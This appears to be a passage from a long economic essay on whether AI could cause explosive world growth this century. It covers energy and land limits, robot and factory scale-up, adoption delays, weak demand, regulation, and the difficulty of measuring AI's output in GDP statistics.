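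*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses the same logic to warn that AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. If all energy use grew that fast, it would take 63 years to match the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) goes further and argues that such constraints tighten so quickly that AI can't cause explosive growth at all. The table supports the claim that they tighten quickly, but not the claim that they rule out explosive growth. Thirteen years of 30% growth would still be explosive, and would leave the economy 30 times as large.

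World output is now about $13,000 per person. If the energy needed per unit of output stayed the same, 27 times as much energy would support an economy 27 times as large. That would provide about $280,000 a year for each of the 10.2 billion people the United Nations expects in 2100. With 100 times as much energy, the figure would be about $1 million. If energy per unit of output kept falling by 1.5% a year until then, the same amounts of energy would support triple those incomes.

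Ordinary growth would stay far below these limits this century. If the economy grew 3% a year, with the same gain in efficiency, the world would use about three times as much energy in 2100 as it does now. At 5% a year, it would use about twelve times as much. At 10% a year from today, energy use would reach 100 times its current level in 58 years, so growth could not safely continue at that rate until 2100.

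Solar panels on the ground largely avoid the heat limit, since they use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Nuclear power, fusion and fossil fuels all add new heat, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would do serious damage long before the heat did. Industry in space could avoid the limit entirely. Forethought estimates that space-based solar power could supply about a billion times more energy than is available on Earth, but an industry on that scale would first have to grow out of industry on Earth.

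### How fast could factories copy themselves?

Even with plenty of room left, the economy can't grow faster than it can build. For solar panels, the basic limit is the energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. For silicon panels this is now about a year. If all their energy went into making new panels, the number of panels could double every eight months. With a quarter of the energy, it could double in just under three years, which is growth of 28% a year. Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that solar energy grew by 30% in 2025, so the industry is already growing about that fast.

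Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated the same limit for a whole economy, meaning the fastest rate at which all its industries could expand together if robots and AI did all the work. He used American government tables of what each industry buys from every other. Steelmaking, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and making machinery needs steel. Binder assumed the production methods of 2017, with no new technology beyond the automation itself.

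The table gives the results from his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* for factories running around the clock, as in wartime. Each row adds a complication to the one above.

| What the estimate includes | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, with all output reinvested | 134% | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and AI computing | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Mining, oil and gas that need twice as much capital | 101% | 1.0 years |
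| A one-month wait for equipment and six months for buildings | 80% | 1.2 years |
| People consuming a little under half the output | 38% | 2.2 years |

These rates are far above the 1.7% that investment alone would produce in an automated economy with today's saving and capital. Binder's economy reinvests much more, runs its machines day and night, and makes mainly what it needs to copy itself. Machinery makes up 17% of its output instead of 1%, and it produces much less of everything consumers buy. Such an economy would probably need more energy per unit of output than today's, so it would reach the limits in the previous table sooner.

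Energy supply makes a bigger difference than most of the complications in the table. Binder estimates that enough oil is left to build roughly one more economy the size of today's, but not four more. If the economy ran on solar power and batteries at the prices expected for 2030, growth would fall from the 120% a year in the second row to 57%. Adding the delays and consumption from the later rows lowers it to roughly 22%. By this rough calculation, a fully automated solar economy would not grow explosively unless its technology improved.

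The cost of robots matters too. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in Binder's own series, a tenfold rise lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. One reader, commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck but probably wouldn't prevent fast growth.

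A later part of the series argues that designing factories for cheap robots could raise the growth rate, because today's factories are designed to save labor and contain many things that only human workers need. Binder also notes that his result is similar to earlier estimates that assume full automation, including a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought.

Binder measured physical output, not GWP, and his growth rates are maximums for an economy already built to expand. Today's economy would need years to reach that state. He estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time, and that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

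### Where would the first robots come from?

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière (2026) argue in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that this pace is a poor guide to the future, because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity rather than for work. The mature robotic arm industry makes 570,000 arms a year, and its production takes about eight years to double.

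Demand would be much stronger if robots could do most manual jobs. Denain and Rivière looked at wartime industries to see how much stronger demand might speed up production. American production of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and then rose 2.8-fold a year. American production of synthetic rubber grew even faster, but building that industry from almost nothing took four years.

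A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. The world now makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry used any.

If robots became this capable at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, 10 million robots a year would add the equivalent of 40 million workers a year, about 1% of the human workforce. If production doubled every year after that, the robots would match the whole workforce six or seven years later. Denain and Rivière did not count robots that help to build robots, which would shorten this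 time, mostly after the first few waves of robots.

### Is there enough power for AI?

By Binder's middle estimate, a server with eight AI chips could do the work of about 130 people and would use about 12 kilowatts. Replacing the thinking of all 3.6 billion workers would then take 28 million servers and about 330 gigawatts (GW), which is 9% of the world's average electricity generation of about 3,600 GW. If each replacement also needed a robot body, the robots would use another 900 GW.

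Electricity supply isn't growing fast enough to provide this quickly. Ember reports that demand grew by 3.0% in 2025, or about 110 GW. At that rate, powering servers for the whole workforce would take three years of growth, leaving nothing for electric cars, air conditioning or new factories. Powering the robots would take another eight years.

The estimate for servers could also be very wrong, because plausible estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by up to a factor of 10,000. If AI needed ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, the servers would use nearly all the electricity the world now generates. More efficient chips would reduce the electricity needed, as they have in the past. Electricity is therefore more likely to limit how quickly AI workers spread in the first decade than how many there can eventually be.

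### Land and minerals

If solar panels covered all the world's land and converted a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they would produce roughly 5,500 TW. An all-electric economy 100 times the size of today's would need about 800 TW, so its panels would cover 15% of the land, an area larger than Russia. Solar farms leave gaps between panels, which might double the area. An economy ten times the size of today's would need a tenth as much land, and deserts could supply most of it.

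Minerals would hardly slow the first few doublings. Binder considers copper the most restrictive of the metals used in bulk. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of it so far, and nearly all of that is still in use in buildings and equipment. He estimates that a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much mining capital as now in an economy twice as large, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would do little to slow overall growth. Aluminum can also replace copper in most wiring, though the cables have to be thicker.

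However, his estimates only go up to an economy ten times today's size. An economy 100 times today's size, built the same way, would need 80 billion tonnes of copper. The total amount in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, is estimated at 5 to 6 billion tonnes, so such an economy would have to use other materials instead of copper almost everywhere. That may well be possible, but tables from 2017 can't show how fast that economy would grow.

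### Experiments that take years

Some tests take a fixed time however many researchers there are. A crop trial needs a growing season, and finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years. If the economy grew by 30% a year, it would be 14 times as large after those ten years.

AI could help by running many trials at once, simulating some of them and looking for early signs of success. But parallel trials don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If each generation of a technology takes two years to test, it would have to be 69% better than the last for the technology to improve by 30% a year.

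These delays would not stop the growth that Binder describes, because it comes from building more of what people already know how to make. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At 30% a year, the economy would grow tenfold in nine years, which is barely long enough to finish one long medical trial. Once people had enough of the existing products, the time needed to test new ones could slow growth.

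### How long might a boom last?

Binder's estimates give a rough idea of how fast a solar-powered economy might grow in a boom. If total output grew only as fast as he forecasts for electricity, it would double in the first four years and again in the next two. It would then grow 22% a year, reaching 27 times its starting size about 15 years into the boom and 100 times after about 22. All of this growth could happen this century if the boom began before the late 2070s.

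Most of the uncertainty about timing comes from earlier steps, since nobody knows when machines will be able to do all the work. A few years spent building power plants and gear factories would matter much less. Limits on how large the economy can get probably matter even less. Even if shortages of land or copper ended the boom when the economy had grown only tenfold, that growth would have taken about 11 years, compared with 78 years at 3% a year.

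## Would people, firms and governments adopt AI fast enough?

Slow adoption, weak demand and strict rules could easily keep economic growth below 10% a year for the next 10 or 15 years. They are less likely to prevent growth from accelerating later this century, because they mostly delay the gains from AI rather than reduce them.

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth soon:

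- AI automates work quickly in every part of the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and don't shift to things that still need people or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The list may be stricter than necessary, because in the models of Trammell and Korinek and Binder, machines that make more machines bring very fast growth even without automated research. But such an economy would take years to build, and Moll and Imas's argument covers only the next 10 to 15 years, not 2080 or 2100. Moll has bet money on a version of their argument.

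They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten. The table shows the growth rates needed to reach a given gain over different periods.

| Total rise in output | Over 15 years | Over 25 years | Over 40 years |
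|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.7% a year | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 10-fold | 17% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 100-fold | 36% | 20% | 12% |

### The wait for electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the 1920s, about 40 years after the power station opened.

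Most of the delay came from the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with one large motor, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this often required a new factory, and an owner whose steam engine still worked had little reason to build one.

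Computers took about as long. Businesses began buying them in the early 1950s, and the first microprocessor went on sale in 1971. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only around 1995, and the faster growth lasted about a decade. The economist Diane Coyle estimates in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that broadband internet added about one percentage point a year to growth in the late 1990s.

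The IMF (2026) attributes such delays to the other investments firms have to make, in skills, management and new ways of organizing work. It finds the same pattern with AI so far: many firms are experimenting, but fewer use it at scale. Checking AI's work also takes time. MIT Sloan's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* describes a paper in which the value of AI depends on closing the gap between what it can do and what people can check. If AI does an hour's task in one minute but a person needs 20 minutes to check the result, that person gets about three times as much done, rather than 60 times as much.

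There are good reasons to expect a shorter wait this time. Much AI runs on computers that firms already own. AI agents can also help with their own adoption by connecting old databases, rewriting procedures and training staff, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign factories. And new firms can replace those that are slow to adopt AI. If firms that rely on AI start with 1% of a market, and their sales grow by half each year relative to their rivals' sales, they have about half the market after 11 years.

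This could easily happen in software or accounting. It is harder in health care or electricity supply, where a new firm needs licenses and expensive buildings, and where governments often run the existing organizations. Moll and Imas suspect that predictions of double-digit growth often come from people who extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. Working at an AI company gives someone little basis for judging how quickly a hospital will change.

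Even successful adoption might bring only a temporary acceleration. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. It contrasts this with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research itself. Growth in 2090 depends more on whether AI improves research, as the microscope did, than on whether firms take 10 years or 30 to adopt it.

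### If machines earn the income, who buys the output?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing and then the harvesting, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but they produce 200 because nobody will pay for more.

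A simple model shows how this could happen in a larger economy. Output equals what people spend, and there is no investment yet:

$$Y = \frac{B}{1-c}, \qquad c = 0.9s + 0.2(1-s)$$

Here $B$ is spending that doesn't depend on income, $s$ is labor's share of income, and $c$ is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. With $B$ at 38 and $s$ at 0.6, $c$ is 0.62 and output is 100. Suppose automation cuts $s$ to 0.05 and prices fall by 30%, but $B$ rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Then $c$ is 0.235 and output falls to 52.

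Whether output shrinks depends mostly on how far $B$ rises. If $B$ doubled, output would shrink only if labor's share fell below 6%. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labor's share falls from 60% to 45%. With that drop, a 28% rise in $B$ would be enough to keep output from falling.

Wages can rise even if labor's share of income falls. If output rose tenfold while labor's share fell from 60% to 10%, workers would together earn 67% more than before. In the extreme scenario, where GDP is 32% higher and labor's share is 45%, their total income would be about 1% lower.

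Owners can also invest the money they don't spend, and a new machine counts as output just as a loaf of bread does. Imas adds investment to the example, starting at 15% of output. After wages collapse, investment would have to exceed 50% to keep output at 100. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects. Without such a rise, output falls to about 37. Yet Binder assumes investment of just over half of output for a boom with consumption. If owners expect good returns, the saving that causes a slump in Imas's example would pay for very fast growth.

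The main disagreement is over whether firms would expect good returns. Firms build machines to sell something eventually, so even a factory that makes machines for other factories depends on customers buying the final product. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that automation could raise investment's share of output so far that the consumer market becomes too small to reward further AI innovation. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, uses that model in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) to describe how firms might foresee the smaller market and decide not to automate the next task. Productivity would then stall even though the technology could do more.

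In other models, the problem is the opposite, and people save too little. Imas describes one by the economist Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which young people save for retirement out of their wages. When software lasts longer, income first rises by 7.8%. But old code then competes with new programmers, so wages fall by 25% and people save less. The capital stock shrinks by 65%, and income ends up 4.2% below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to respond.

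Imas concludes that an outright decline is unlikely but that weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. People keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Governments could also give everyone a share of the income from capital, as Alaska does on a small scale with its oil fund.

Most of the world's people want far more than they have, but they need income to buy it. If a few countries owned most of the machines, that income would have to reach people elsewhere through trade, investment or aid. Weak demand could therefore slow growth for years, but it could do so until 2100 only if governments left machines idle for decades while people who needed the output had no money to buy it.

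### How much damage could cyberattacks do?

AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster, which directly threatens the financial system, according to Vision IAS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) spending may not be sustainable* (2026), a summary of the BIS report. An economy that relied on AI for most of its work would also lose more if attackers shut its computers down.

Past cyberattacks have done little damage relative to the size of the world economy. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017 that spread to companies around the world, did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate, or roughly 0.01% of world output that year. A far worse attack that stopped all production for a month would cost about 8% of a year's output. But if the factories survived, growth would rebound as it did in 2021.

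Attacks would have to destroy a lot of capital every year to reduce growth for decades. In the simplest model of an automated economy, losing another 1% of capital a year lowers growth by one percentage point. Cutting growth from 30% to 10% would therefore take destruction closer to the scale of war than of crime, with a fifth of all machines and buildings lost every year.

Fear of cyberattacks seems more likely to slow growth than the damage they cause. A bank or a power company may refuse to let AI agents control its systems until it trusts their security. This would delay automation in industries that others depend on. But AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses, so the delay could be short if defense improves as quickly as attack.

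### Could rules hold AI back?

Many countries allow only licensed people to prescribe drugs or approve building designs. Such a rule can turn a task into a weak link even if a machine could do it perfectly. The effect on total output would be the same as if customers insisted on a person doing the work, so it would depend on how much of GDP came from work the law reserved for people.

Liability has a less predictable effect. If a hospital has to pay for an AI system's mistakes, it may keep a doctor to check every decision. But if nobody knows who would have to pay, the hospital may not buy the system at all, so a clear law could speed up adoption.

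Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation. They judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but counted the strength of regulation among the open questions. They doubted that rules would hold mainly because governments that allowed AI to do more work would become much richer than those that didn't.

Samuel Hammond argued nearly the opposite in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He thinks present institutions couldn't support anything like 30% growth, so anyone who expects it to happen despite the rules is also predicting large violations of property rights and a change of regime. Erdil and Besiroglu had pointed to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year. Besiroglu also says in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit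 rates. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base. A person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be deadly.

China is good evidence that institutions can cope with 10% annual growth when a government is determined to achieve it, but not that they could cope with 30%. At 30%, a country would have to double its factories and power lines in under three years, and in many rich countries getting permission for one large power line can take longer than that.

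Many countries held back nuclear power, even though it was a valuable technology. It supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supplies about 9% now. High costs explain part of the decline, but strict safety rules and public opposition raised those costs. Competition between countries didn't reverse the decline. The reward for using AI would be far larger, though, because cheap labor is useful in every industry, while nuclear plants only make electricity, which other plants can also make.

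Governments might also slow AI down on purpose. In a 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, according to EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause development of advanced AI in the United States.

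A pause of this kind would leave firms free to adopt AI that already exists, so growth could still rise somewhat. It would delay full automation, but how long the delay lasted would depend on other countries. If a country with 1% of world output allowed full automation and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 2%, it would produce more than half of the world's output after 20 years. No small country could do this alone, because it would need advanced chips and machinery from abroad. The few governments that control those supplies could enforce a slowdown for a long time if they agreed on it, but each would be giving up a great deal.

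### What a long delay would leave

If AI took as long to raise productivity as electricity did, counting from 2026, growth would accelerate around 2070. Even if that happened in 2076, 24 years of the century would remain. Growth of 5% a year would triple the economy in that time, and growth of 10% would multiply it by ten. So even if obstacles rule out double-digit growth by 2040, there would still be plenty of time for it later in the century. Hammond himself expects AI to speed up growth temporarily, possibly quite dramatically, before growth slows as people use up the new possibilities.

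We may also get little warning of an acceleration, because growth could stay steady until it begins, as with Hanson's growth modes. *The Third Great Transition* (Galor, 2026) describes a theory in which productivity growth stays steady while AI's abilities rise towards the level at which it can innovate without people. Once AI reaches that level, growth either jumps to a much higher steady rate or keeps accelerating.

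## Would an AI boom show up in measured real output?

An AI boom would show up in measured real output if it led to a huge number of new power plants and factories. If it mostly made cognitive work cheaper, it might add only a percentage point or two to measured growth, even if it greatly improved people's lives. This is partly because statisticians miss some improvements in quality. Measured growth also weights each product by its share of spending, so a product's growth counts for less as that share falls.

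### Adding apples and oranges

Statisticians usually deflate spending on each product with that product's own price index. Adding up different products is harder, because their prices change at different rates. *Estimating Methods* (2023), a handbook by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, gives a simple example. People buy 10 apples and 30 oranges one year and 20 of each the next. Apples go from 20 to 25 cents each and oranges from 10 to 20 cents. Fruit output grows by 20% at the first year's prices but by only 6% at the second year's, because oranges, which people buy fewer of, have become more expensive relative to apples.

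Neither answer is wrong, so BEA takes the geometric mean of the two, using a formula that the economist Irving Fisher made popular:

$$1+g = \sqrt{\frac{\sum p_0 q_1}{\sum p_0 q_0}\times\frac{\sum p_1 q_1}{\sum p_1 q_0}}$$

Here $p$ stands for prices, $q$ for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the two years. For the fruit, the formula gives 12.7% growth. A chained index applies the formula to each pair of consecutive years and multiplies the results. Each product's growth then counts roughly in proportion to its recent share of spending.

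Until 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated how much the choice of year mattered. The American economy grew in 1998 by 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computing power was extremely expensive in 1970, so at that year's prices the growth in computers dominates the total and could be mistaken for the start of explosive economic growth.

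### One economy, several growth rates

Suppose an economy produces only AI work and haircuts, and people start out spending $50 on each. Every year the quantity of AI work doubles and its price halves, while nothing changes for haircuts. Spending on AI work stays at $50, so nominal output is always $100.

At the starting prices, output rises 50% in the first year, from $100 to $150. At the new prices, the original AI work would have cost only $25, so output rises 33%, from $75 to $100. Fisher's formula gives 41%. Over ten years, the differences between the methods' results grow much larger.

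| Method | Growth in first year | Growth in tenth year | Total rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices at the start | 50% | 100% | 513-fold |
| Prices after ten years | 0.1% | 33% | 2-fold |
| Chained index | 41% | 41% | 32-fold |
| Chained index, if the price of AI work falls by three-quarters a year | 34% | 0.1% | 2.1-fold |

Fixed starting prices are especially misleading about acceleration. They make measured growth rise from 50% to 100% a year although nothing in this economy has sped up, while chained growth stays at 41%. *A Two-Sector Approach to Modeling U.S. NIPA Data* (Whelan 2001) shows that chained totals settle at steady growth rates even if technology for making durable goods always improves faster than other technology.

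The last row has the same quantities as the others, with AI work doubling every year. But the price of AI work falls so fast that spending on it halves each year. Its share of total spending drops from 50% to 0.1%, so measured growth almost stops.

The index is supposed to do that, because it uses a product's price to measure what a little more of it is worth to buyers. If sellers have to cut the price by three-quarters to sell twice as much, buyers don't value the extra very highly. In the last row, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. At that value, even unlimited AI work could only double output in this economy, and the chained index comes close to that limit.

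Chained growth also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the path the economy takes. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) describes three imaginary countries that start and end identical, but whose statisticians would measure growth rates ranging from 2% to 3.5%. Over 50 years, that gap would make one economy look twice as large as another. Small errors in each year's figure can also compound when statisticians multiply the figures together, a problem that *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (2023) calls chain drift.

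If relative prices hardly change, all these methods give nearly the same answer. If they change as fast as in this example, real growth has no single correct value, and the chained index is a sensible convention.

### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

The example also assumes that everyone knows the price of AI work. In practice, statisticians have to decide how much of a price change reflects a better product. The simplest method is to follow the price of the same model over time. This works well for standard goods, but it misses improvements that arrive in a new model at the old model's price.

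A hedonic index deals with this by estimating how prices depend on features such as speed and memory, then tracking the price of a fixed set of features. According to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), American figures that hold a computer's features constant show prices falling by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, though few people in 2018 would have wanted a 2005 computer.

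For AI, the measured fall in prices depends heavily on the method. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected posted prices for 3,208 AI models and used benchmark tests to estimate the capability of several hundred of them. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year, while the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%).

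Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, instead tracked the cheapest model at each level of capability. They found that the price per token, the word fragment that AI companies charge for, fell by about 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so they estimate that the effective price fell by 94% a year. The table applies each price change to 142% growth in spending, their estimate for American AI computing in 2025.

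| Method | Price change per year | Real growth in AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own price (Zhu) | −7% | 160% |
| Constant capability (Zhu) | −40% | 300% |
| Cheapest model at each level (Korinek and McKelvey) | −94% | 3,800% |

The official method for software in the American consumer price index is closest to the first row and almost certainly misses a lot. But the last row may overcorrect, since many buyers don't use the cheapest model and high test scores don't always mean AI is more useful.

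Zhu's estimate is also fragile. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that models might have seen the answers in training. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it removed more than half of the estimated price fall under two of the three statistical methods. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, which is closer to what buyers care about, though the data on tasks were limited.

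### How much growth have statisticians missed before?

In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus studied the price of light, from candles to fluorescent bulbs. Conventional indexes tracked the prices of lamps and fuel rather than the price of the light people wanted from them. Nordhaus found that such indexes had overstated the price of light by a factor of roughly 1,000 since 1800, or about 3.6% a year. This is an extreme case, because few products have improved that much.

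The Boskin Commission, a group of economists advising the US Senate, reported in 1996 that the official consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, including 0.6 points from new products and better quality. Chaining fixes only one of the smaller problems, the error that arises when people switch to kinds of goods that have become relatively cheaper. BEA acknowledged at the time that chaining does not fix errors inside the detailed price indexes, such as those that arise when shoppers switch from romaine to iceberg lettuce.

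New products make real growth hard to measure because they have no earlier price. The American price index for telephone services rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones, according to a 1999 study that Korinek and McKelvey cite. Many products vanish because better ones replace them, but statisticians often assume that a vanished product's price would have moved like the prices of surviving products. Philippe Aghion and four coauthors estimated that this assumption led to American growth being understated by at least half a percentage point a year between 1983 and 2013.

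Free services are even harder to measure. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up various online services for a year. The median answer was about $17,500 for search engines and $8,400 for email. Such answers are difficult to use because the values of a few services add up to most of a typical income. A later study led by Brynjolfsson found that counting Facebook's value would have added only about 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

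Korinek and McKelvey accept that measurement errors like these were real but too small to explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004, as some people had hoped they would. The economist Chad Syverson calculated that without the slowdown, American GDP in 2015 would have been nearly $3 trillion higher. Most estimates of the value of free internet services were far smaller. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of other countries, and it did not slow more in those that used more digital technology.

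Syverson's argument concerns changes in how much statisticians understate growth. If they always understate it by one percentage point, an acceleration from 3% to 5% appears as one from 2% to 4%. To hide an acceleration, AI would have to make the error much larger than it has been.

### Where AI enters GDP

The American national accounts have no separate line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Korinek and McKelvey therefore built their own estimate from data centers' electricity use and the rental prices of chips. They estimate that in 2025, American spending on AI computing reached $219 billion, computing capacity more than tripled, and quality-adjusted AI output grew by about 2,300%.

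They also calculated an "AI GDP", which is the value of AI services and newly trained models minus electricity and labor. It was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the American economy. In 2023 dollars, it was $31 trillion, more than the whole American economy produces. This doesn't mean AI is bigger than everything else, because figures of this kind exaggerate the importance of products whose prices have fallen sharply, as BEA warns in its handbook. Subtracting the $31 trillion from real GDP to see what is left would be equally misleading, a mistake that Whelan found people making with computers.

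If all of these quality improvements had passed directly into final goods and services, they would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound. Even this bound depends on how often statisticians update the index's weights. A rough calculation from their figures puts AI's total contribution in 2025 at about 5 points with annual updates, but about 2 points with quarterly ones.

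The growth that official figures miss is probably much smaller, because firms buy AI largely to make other things. Suppose AI lets an accountant cut the price of a tax return from $200 to $150. The price index for tax returns will include that gain even if nobody knows how fast AI is improving. Some of this seems to be happening already, as Highfill and Samuels found in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026) that industries that use more AI charge lower prices.

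Gains from AI are easier to miss when a service has no market price. Many countries value public services at what they cost to provide. If AI let a school teach equally well with half the staff, its measured output could fall. AI features that software companies add without raising the price can also go uncounted, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*.

When a family uses a free chatbot for its tax return instead of paying an accountant $200, that $200 disappears from GDP, although the family is better off and can spend the money on something else. Korinek and colleagues leave AI's use in the home out of their growth scenarios because most of it falls outside GDP. Household robots would add to the output that GDP misses. Statisticians estimate the value of unpaid housework in separate accounts, but they base it on the hours people spend, so a robot that did all the cleaning would lower measured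 household output.

Such separate accounts, called satellite accounts, show part of the economy in more detail without changing GDP. One of them put the digital economy at 10.0% of American GDP in 2022 (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026). In June, BEA (2026) promised to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year.

### Errors in the other direction

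Measured growth can also be too high. Conversable Economist points out that more capable AI isn't necessarily more valuable to its users, so a 2,000% increase in quality-adjusted output may be worth far less than that to them. Korinek and McKelvey agree that people often use a powerful model for a simple task. GDP also leaves out some of the harm AI may do. Brookings lists cyberattacks, loss of privacy and the lost value of creative work that companies use to train AI.

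Other errors change direction over time. Firms that adopt AI spend heavily on preparing data and reorganizing work, and Brookings notes that the accounts mostly treat this spending as a running cost instead of an investment. Measured growth is therefore too low while firms are building these systems, and too high once the systems start to raise output. This could make an acceleration look sharper than it was.

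The growth that statisticians miss is roughly a product's share of final spending times the annual price fall they fail to record. Zhu's two price measures differ by about 44 percentage points a year in logarithms. Missing that much would hide about 0.4 points of growth if AI were 1% of final spending. At 10%, it would hide more than 4 points, enough to conceal a return to the pace of the postwar boom. But AI's share may never get that high if its price keeps falling rapidly.

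Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to show up more clearly in GDP once it replaces workers instead of helping them. Buyers would then compare its price with wages rather than with last year's AI, so the price might stop falling so fast. Growth in computing capacity would raise GDP more directly, perhaps suddenly. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise think measurement errors are unlikely to be large and systematic enough to hide growth of 30% a year. Their judgment is convincing for a boom in physical production, but less so for one in which AI gives people enormous amounts of nearly free advice, entertainment and care.

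### The same problem over centuries

Comparisons with the distant past suffer from all of these errors. De Long multiplied modern incomes by four to allow for products that did not exist in 1800, while Roodman left the adjustment out. No index can value an antibiotic in terms of 1800 goods such as candles or horses, because nobody could buy one then at any price.

Applying the same correction to growth every year gives absurd results over long periods. Suppose statisticians had understated world growth by the Boskin Commission's 1.1 percentage points in every year from 1820 to 1996. Average income in 1820 would then have been about $100 in 1990 dollars, a quarter of what Maddison took as bare subsistence, instead of $700. Either the error was smaller for most of that time, or we can't use a single number to compare such different ways of life.

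Better statistics could make growth appear to accelerate even if it hadn't. If agencies started adjusting AI prices for quality much more thoroughly than they ever adjusted the prices of light or medicine, growth would look faster after the change than before it. Comparing GWP growth in 2080 with growth today would therefore require figures calculated with the same methods.

### Could the answer be "no" while life gets much better?

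Much of the benefit of an AI boom might not show up in measured real output. If AI found a cheap cure for most cancers, gave every child a free private tutor and let people work half as many hours, hospitals would sell fewer treatments and schools might spend less. Gross world product (GWP) would not count the extra years of life or the free time. Real GWP might grow by only 2% a year while living standards improved more than they ever have.

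Measured output could also rise faster than most people's living standards. In Binder's calculation for a fully automated economy, a little more than half of output goes into building more machines, so GWP could soar well before people consumed much more. The gains might also go to a small minority. *GAGI* (2026) adjusts GDP per person for inequality and inflation, and finds that unadjusted GDP has looked better than the adjusted measure in all seven G7 countries since 2010.

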